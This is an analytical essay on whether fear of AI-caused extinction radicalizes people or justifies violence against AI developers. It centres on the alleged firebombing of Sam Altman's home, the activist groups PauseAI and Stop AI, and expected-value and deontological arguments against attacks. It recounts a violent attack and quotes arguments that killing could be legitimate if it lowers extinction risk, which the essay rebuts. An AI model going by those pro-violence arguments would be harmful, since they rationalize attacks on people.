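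### Daniel Moreno-Gama

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public Discord chat server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI says none of his messages explicitly called for violence and that he never had an official role. He also joined Stop AI's online forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he received a firm yes and stopped posting, several months before the attack. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

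Prosecutors allege that on April 10, 2026, Moreno-Gama threw a firebomb at Altman's home, setting a gate on fire. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested him there with a document titled "Your Last Warning." According to the federal complaint, as summarized in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026), he used the document to advocate killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, admit that he had tried to kill Altman, and ask others to join him. He also wrote of humanity's "impending extinction," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*.

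If the complaint is accurate, this motive fits the critics' claim much better than anything known about the Zizians. Moreno-Gama faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, as well as eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder. ABC News (2026) reported that the second count concerns a security guard at Altman's home. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5 and could spend life in prison if convicted.

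His lawyers say he was mentally ill. At the bail hearing in May, public defender Diamond Ward told the judge that he had sought treatment for problems including psychosis, had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. The prosecutor replied that he had planned the attack for weeks, and complained that the defense had blacked out most of a doctor's report. Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that the defendant might be seriously ill but kept him in jail to protect the public, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. In April, District Attorney Brooke Jenkins had said there was no evidence of mental illness and that she saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be," according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*.

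At the most recent hearing with a reported outcome, on July 8, the court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment and may avoid a conviction. Ward said the defense was not seeking diversion for now, and that Moreno-Gama had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In June, police were also trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout, and were considering whether she had helped him, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*.

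A person can be psychotic and also act on an ideology. People in psychosis can make plans over weeks, and their delusions often draw on ideas they have met elsewhere. Fear of AI might then explain why Moreno-Gama chose Altman without explaining why he became violent. The timing gives the defense some support, because he had spent about two years around PauseAI before his treatment began, and the attack came two months after it began. But he may have posted his question about violence to Stop AI's forum before he saw a psychiatrist. He could still have been ill by then, since people often have symptoms for some time before they seek help.

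### How expecting extinction could make violence easier

Critics describe three ways in which fear of extinction could lead to violence. The first is that people who expect imminent doom have no long-term consequences to fear from acting. Someone who is certain that everyone will be dead in three years has little reason to treat a 20-year prison sentence as worse than a three-year one. Kirchner's remark about criminal records follows this logic. Abrams (2026) makes the more general claim in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that people who think the end is near will tolerate more risk, and so be more willing to support or commit extreme acts.

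The second step is seeing opponents as murderers. Stop AI said its blockades were meant to slow OpenAI down in its "attempted murder of everyone." Someone who takes that literally may see attacking an AI executive as defending the victims. This step adds an enemy, which most of McCauley and Moskalenko's mechanisms need and which AI doom lacks on its own.

The third is that activists raise the stakes to prove their commitment. City Journal describes a community that "keeps ratcheting up the moral stakes." In Stop AI's short history, for example, members went from protests to blockades and repeated arrests, and Reichstadter went on a 30-day hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic, another AI company. Terrorism researchers would call this extremity shift.

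The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the Techdirt article, had asked in December 2024 whether the Stop AI movement was "creating the next Unabomber." Weiss-Blatt argues that talk of imminent doom can radicalize young, anxious people even when the speaker never mentions violence. The article's evidence is mostly a record of what Stop AI's members said and did, and a comparison to doomsday cults. City Journal lists the conditions for a "righteous assassin": a disaffected young person, preoccupied with abstract risks and sure of being right, in a community that encourages this. Neither article draws on terrorism research, and many activists who never hurt anyone would also fit City Journal's description.

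Abrams, a fellow at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, draws on terrorism research to compare fear of AI with the apocalyptic beliefs of two movements. The Islamic State used such beliefs to justify brutality, and white supremacist "accelerationists" try to hasten the collapse of society. But both movements encourage violence, so they are not evidence of how apocalyptic belief affects groups that forbid it. Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said they were living in the end times, though very few of them have attacked anyone. Abrams counts the Zizians as people who embraced violence to stop AI, but the known facts better fit City Journal's view that their alleged killings were unconnected to AI activism.

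The account of future consequences is also incomplete. It explains why a person might stop fearing prison, but not why they would throw a firebomb rather than block a door or go on hunger strike.

Some warnings of violence came from inside the effective altruism community. In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's public messaging, one participant predicted that promoting the most extreme version of AI risk would lead to terrorist acts against AI hardware or people who work on AI, and that these acts would discredit AI safety and possibly effective altruism as a whole. After the attack on Altman's home, Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told The Washington Post that it was wrong to blame the AI safety community. But Covarrubias acknowledged that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, and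 called for a continuing effort to prevent radicalization.

### What the groups and the companies did

Stop AI's behavior is hard to reconcile with the critics' argument. Its members reported their own co-founder, Kirchner, to the police and warned the companies they were campaigning against. If the group had been radicalizing them, one would expect them to defend him or keep quiet. City Journal credits them for this, and says that only one of its conditions for producing an assassin was missing, a circle of supporters willing to look the other way. In Moreno-Gama's case, the forum's rule against talk of violence worked as intended, although it also ended the group's contact with him.

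Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organizing matters more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do." Bartlett, Birdwell and King compared terrorists with peaceful radicals and found that the peaceful ones had protested more, which gives her claim some support. Kirchner is a counterexample, since he had more opportunity for nonviolent protest than almost anyone. Lubrano told Goldman that it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups like Stop AI, and that ignoring their concerns can feed resentment.

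People also make threats over AI because of other grievances. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton research group that tracks political violence, counted at least six cases in the year before April 2026 in which people threatened or harassed local officials over AI policy or data centers. Residents mostly object to data centers because of noise and higher power bills. The political scientist Robert Pape has found that a growing number of Americans tolerate violence against public officials or corporations. If that trend underlies attacks on AI companies, some would probably occur even without warnings of extinction.

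After the attack on Altman's home, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should look at what they had "helped incite." Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* replies that the heads of AI companies have issued the same warnings. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." In 2023 he, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Abrams makes a similar point and asks the industry to base its warnings on "facts and not fear." That advice is hard to follow if the facts are frightening, and *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* questions what toning down the rhetoric would mean when the companies expect such powerful AI within a few years.

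This reply is a good answer to anyone who blames only activists, but it does not show that the warnings are harmless, since they could be dangerous whoever gives them. It also overlooks the difference between Altman's statement that AI might end humanity and the claim by Stop AI's founders that his company was trying to murder everyone. If the founders' claim is the dangerous one, activists could drop it and still describe the risk as they see it.

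### What the number of peaceful believers can show

Believing that AI is likely to kill everyone is clearly not sufficient to make someone violent. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, which Our World in Data reported in November, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. That is roughly 200 million adults, and only a handful of people stand accused of violence or threats because of this fear. Many of the 200 million are only somewhat worried and would not say that AI is likely to kill everyone, but if even one in a hundred believes it, two million people do.

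The belief can still add risk, although almost everyone who holds it is peaceful. Smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it. Suppose that one in 100 million adults would carry out an attack in a given year whatever they thought about AI, and that fear of extinction doubles the risk. Then 200 million frightened adults would include four attackers a year instead of two, and the fear would be responsible for half of the attacks.

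To find out whether fear of extinction raises the risk of violence, researchers would have to compare people who have it with people who don't, matched on age, mental health and involvement in politics, and count political violence of every kind. Counting only attacks motivated by that fear would guarantee a positive result, because nobody without the fear can commit one. It would also miss the possibility that some attackers would otherwise have chosen a different cause. Attacks are so rare that this comparison is close to impossible. At the rates in the example, a study that followed a million frightened people for a year would find an average of 0.02 attackers.

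A more practical study would compare people accused of attacks with peaceful members of PauseAI and Stop AI. It could test whether the accused were more isolated, more often ill, or more convinced that lawful protest had failed. But it could not measure how much fear of extinction contributes to violence, because everyone in the study would have that fear.

Researchers could ask the same people how likely they think AI is to kill everyone and whether violence against its developers is ever justified. A link between the two answers could still have another cause, such as a general hostility to powerful institutions, so an experiment would be better. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a warning of extinction, the same warning with a passage calling AI developers murderers, or an unrelated text, and then ask about violence. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of the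 warning from the effect of the accusation. If 5 percent of the people who read the unrelated text approved of violence, an experiment with about 2,200 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 7 percent in another group. It would measure only radicalization of opinion, however, and few people with radical opinions ever act on them.

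## Does believing in AI doom justify violence?

Nearly everyone who expects AI to kill humanity rejects violence against the people developing it. Some critics conclude that these believers are inconsistent or don't mean what they say. Alexander Campbell, founder of Rose.AI, made a version of this argument in "The 'Rational' Conclusion" (*Campbell Ramble*). After the attack on Sam Altman's home, Jordan Schachtel made a similar case in "AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology" (*Dossier*, 2026).

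Schachtel starts from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. On this view, a larger harm justifies a more extreme response, and no harm is larger than extinction. Schachtel therefore argues that belief in AI doom sets "no logical ceiling on justified action." Schachtel accepts that PauseAI and Stop AI seem sincere when they condemn violence, but says they have never explained what their followers should do if lawful methods fail.

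### The expected-value argument

The strongest version of the claim that believing in AI doom justifies violence uses expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. About 8 billion people are alive, so an act that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. By this reasoning, a strict utilitarian would count the act as a large net gain even if it killed someone.

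This calculation assumes that the act lowers the risk. Suppose instead that it has a 10 percent chance of lowering the risk by one in a million, a 50 percent chance of raising it by as much, and a 40 percent chance of changing nothing. It then saves 800 lives on average and costs 4,000, for a net loss of 3,200. If p is the chance that the act helps, q the chance that it backfires, r the size of the change in risk and N the number of people alive, then

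expected lives saved = (p − q) × r × N

People who believe in AI doom see the stakes as enormous, but high stakes magnify the harm an attack could do as much as the good. Whether the expected result is positive depends on whether the attack is more likely to help prevent doom than to make it more likely. A person can therefore be sure that AI will kill everyone and still think that an attack would make things worse.

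Critics could reply that when the stakes are high, a would-be attacker needs to show only a tiny difference between p and q. With 8,000 lives at stake, p needs to exceed q by only one part in 8,000 to outweigh one certain death, for someone who counts only lives. But nobody can predict the political effects of an attack to a hundredth of a percentage point. Under this calculation, guessing 30 percent for p and 29.9 percent for q would justify the killing, and swapping the two guesses would reverse the conclusion.

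People who are nearly certain of doom still have something to lose, even if they may not feel that way. If they put the risk at 95 percent, an attack could reduce the 5 percent chance of survival that remains. Someone who puts the risk at exactly 100 percent believes that nothing can help, including violence. Attackers who go to prison also give up years of lawful campaigning, so an attack would have to do more good than that campaigning would have done.

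If the number of lives at stake could justify violence by people who fear AI doom, it could also justify violence by people who want AI developed faster. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026) that some supporters of faster development have called for violence against their opponents. They reason that AI can cure disease, so anyone who delays it is a murderer. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent 1 percent of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 600,000 deaths.

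Some critics go further and treat nonviolence as evidence against the belief itself. The LessWrong post *If you really believed X, you would do violence about it* is named after this inference, which ends "Therefore, not X." The inference fails because whether AI will kill everyone doesn't depend on how the people who fear it behave. Nonviolence is also weak evidence that they are insincere. Many opponents of abortion believe it kills children, and nearly all of them reject attacks on clinics, but few people conclude that they are lying. Some people have given up well-paid jobs at AI companies over the risk, which is some evidence that they are sincere.

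### Would violence slow AI down?

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published days after the attack on Altman's home, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that violence against AI developers could not prevent extinction. He argued that a ban on superhuman AI has to work everywhere, because a system built in Iceland could kill people on the other side of the world. If one executive quit or one company closed, rivals would hire the researchers and buy the chips. Each coal plant that activists stop keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air, but Yudkowsky thinks shutting down 5 percent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5 percent of humanity.

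Yudkowsky compares violence against AI developers to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which won't help however certain the parents are of the diagnosis. He instead proposes a treaty that would gather the specialized chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centers under international supervision. He cites nuclear weapons as a precedent. In 1945, people who expected every country to get the bomb spent years building a coalition for international controls rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines.

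One commenter on the essay objected to this argument because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, while Altman has some influence over AI, so the comparison doesn't match how an attacker probably thinks. Another argued that a delay of even a few months could be valuable if governments used it to agree on a treaty. Yudkowsky himself says less research would mean slightly more time. If so, p is small but not zero, and his case depends on q, the chance that violence makes a treaty harder to reach.

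Violence could backfire in several ways. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, another post from the community, points out that hospitals and emergency services share data centers with AI companies. Damaging those data centers could kill patients and end public sympathy for the cause. AI companies would probably stop listening to anyone sympathetic to safety concerns. Opponents could also stage an attack and blame it on activists. Governments might crack down on lawful dissent. They might also start treating AI as a matter of national security, which would leave less room for public oversight and for cooperation with rival countries.

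The attack on Altman's home has tested these predictions only slightly. Mowshowitz found people using it to argue that nobody should talk about extinction, and at least one who wanted an end to "non-expert activism". Yudkowsky says some supporters of AI openly taunt its critics for being peaceful, which he takes as a sign that these supporters expect to gain from violence. That is weak evidence, since people also taunt their opponents for fun, and one commenter said that a post Yudkowsky had quoted was a joke.

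### Research on violent protest

Yudkowsky also says that, statistically, nonviolent movements do better. The best-known figures come from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them seeking to bring down a government or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Chenoweth gave the same two-to-one ratio for regime change in a 2024 feature in *Nature*.

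Violent campaigns still won about a quarter of the time. Groups may also turn to violence when their cause is already close to hopeless, which would make violence look less effective than it is. And the campaigns were mass movements against a single government, so the figures may not apply to an attack by one person or to campaigners against AI, who want many governments to agree on a policy.

Laboratory studies measure public sympathy more directly. *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Orazani, Tabri and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 results, from 4,598 participants, on how willing outsiders were to support movements that used violent or nonviolent methods. Nonviolent movements got more support, by a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25). This means that a person judging a nonviolent movement would be more supportive than a person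 judging a violent one roughly 57 percent of the time.

In the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, a commenter quoted 0.25 as the effect of nonviolence and −0.04, which is not statistically significant, as the effect of violence. But 0.25 is the difference between nonviolent and violent movements, not between nonviolent protest and no protest. In the studies with a control group, nonviolence raised people's willingness to help by 0.17, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .090), and violence barely changed it (−0.03). The experiments suggest that violence fails to win support, but they don't show that it drives supporters away, so Mowshowitz's claim that "nothing hurts your cause more" needs other evidence.

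Orazani and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, because published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones. A commenter on LessWrong objected that successful violent groups frighten people into silence or compliance, which an experiment with news stories cannot reproduce. Orazani and colleagues also count roadblocks and peaceful occupations of buildings as nonviolent. Stop AI's blockades would therefore count as nonviolent, so the result doesn't show whether they work better or worse than PauseAI's lawful protests.

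Elections provide better evidence of a backlash. Commons Library's *Protest Movements* summarizes Omar Wasow's 2020 study of American civil rights protests in the 1960s. It found that places with nonviolent protests voted more Democratic, in line with the protesters' aims, while places with violent protests voted more Republican. Other political scientists argue that repeated waves of riots can wear a government down until it makes concessions.

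There is little research on how effective protests are. *Do Protests Work*, a critical review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, found only four literature reviews on the subject. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who had reviewed the research put the chance that violent protests don't work at 80 percent and the chance that they backfire at 40 percent. The commenter knew of no good direct evidence on movements that combine a peaceful majority with a violent fringe, which is what the AI safety community would become if attacks continued. On this evidence, p is probably low and q is uncertain. The claim that believers ought to favor violence needs p to be higher than q, so this is enough to defeat it.

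### Lawful force and Yudkowsky's 2023 statements

Other critics say Yudkowsky has already accepted violence in principle. In a 2023 article for *TIME*, he called for an international ban on the largest AI training runs and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." One critic quoted by Mowshowitz argued that someone who accepts this can object to smaller acts of violence only on the grounds that they are less effective.

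In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky replies that lawful force, unlike unlawful force, is predictable. All law rests on force, since police may eventually shoot a person who refuses to pay taxes and then resists arrest. But people can avoid that force by learning what the law requires and obeying it, which they cannot do with the private rules of every possible attacker. He wants governments to announce their threats clearly for the same reason, so that they never have to carry them out. For example, if North Korea built an unmonitored data center with stolen chips, he would have other countries warn it first and then destroy the building with conventional weapons, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation.

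This distinction is clearest inside a country with fair courts. Treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and Yudkowsky has conceded that striking a data center in a country outside the treaty would be extraordinary. The workers there might have broken no laws. A commenter from Russia pointed out that some states write laws so broad that everyone breaks them, which lets officials punish whomever they like. These are serious objections to the proposed treaty, or to trusting governments with it, but supporting the treaty doesn't commit anyone to private violence, just as supporting the police doesn't commit anyone to lynching.

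The dispute over nuclear weapons is about what Yudkowsky said. In a podcast interview in early 2023, he imagined a world that had survived because the United States and China had agreed to use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster of AI chips. He later withdrew the remark and apologized, saying he had spoken off the cuff and did not endorse the idea as policy. In his 2026 essay, he called the claim that he had proposed "nuking datacenters" a fabricated quote, and a commenter replied with the podcast passage. The phrase may be his critics' invention, but he did once describe nuclear enforcement as part of a good outcome.

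### Rules for people who think violence would work

The arguments so far would not restrain someone who had good reason to think that an attack would help. Yudkowsky addressed that case in October 2008 in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He argued that evolution has left people prone to believe they are acting for the good of others when they are really serving themselves. Revolutionaries, for example, begin by believing they are morally better than the rulers they want to replace, and then power corrupts them too. A summary on LessWrong calls this tendency "running on corrupted hardware." When a harmful act seems justified by its results, that feeling is therefore suspect, and even a consequentialist has reason to follow a rule against such acts instead of calculating each time.

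Scott Alexander's *What Deontological Bars?* gives a second reason for such a rule. Alexander, a blogger with a large following among rationalists, concedes that a brilliant forecaster might correctly predict that a particular assassination would do good. But far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than really are. Suppose that ten people are each convinced that an attack would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. One is right, and the other nine would raise it by the same amount. If all ten act, their attacks will on average save 8,000 lives and cause 72,000 deaths. None of them can tell which one is right, so it is better if all ten refuse.

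Alexander has trouble stating the rule exactly. "Act as you would want everyone to act" would require Ukraine to disband its army, since a world without armies would be better. Alexander's improved version forbids acts that would be bad if everyone did them, except where a norm has broken down so badly that keeping it means losing to an enemy who doesn't. Alexander admits that people who want to break a norm will always find signs that it has already failed. Stop AI accused OpenAI of attempting to murder everyone, and someone who took that charge literally could claim the exception.

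Mowshowitz holds that private political violence is always wrong, even when it works, and that threatening it is wrong too. He also asks people who fear AI to stop calling its developers murderers, even if they think the word is accurate. The blogger nablatheta similarly argues in *Terrorism is bad actually* that civilization depends on people settling their conflicts with words.

These rules set the limit that Schachtel says is missing. Under them, if lawful methods fail, believers should keep using lawful methods and accept that they may lose. That is hard to ask of people who expect their children to die, but it is consistent.

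### Is "it would not work" a good enough answer?

Yudkowsky's 2026 essay is mostly about why violence would fail, and some readers asked whether he would support terrorism if it could stop AI. He answered that he had said no such thing, and linked to his 2008 essay. Mowshowitz considers the question unfair. He argues that almost everyone already agrees violence is wrong, so writers concentrate on the less obvious point that it is ineffective.

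Yudkowsky explains that moral appeals leave some people unconvinced, while the practical argument applies to everyone. Someone already planning an attack has probably stopped listening to moral rules. But readers can put their own numbers into a practical argument. One commenter wrote that any action, including killing, is legitimate if it really lowers the chance of doom, but did not claim that violence was the right answer now. The comment drew many downvotes. It shows that the position critics describe exists, but that position comes from adding unrestricted consequentialism to the fear of extinction. Mowshowitz also fears extinction but rejects that position.

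Another commenter opposed violence but was dissatisfied with the debate. The commenter wrote that people get uneasy when they hear a long argument that terrorism fails while they wait for someone to say it is wrong, because a person who sets ordinary morality aside to make that argument might do anything. The commenter suspected that ordinary morality still applies at the end of the world, since that is when people most need to trust one another, but was not sure they could prove it.
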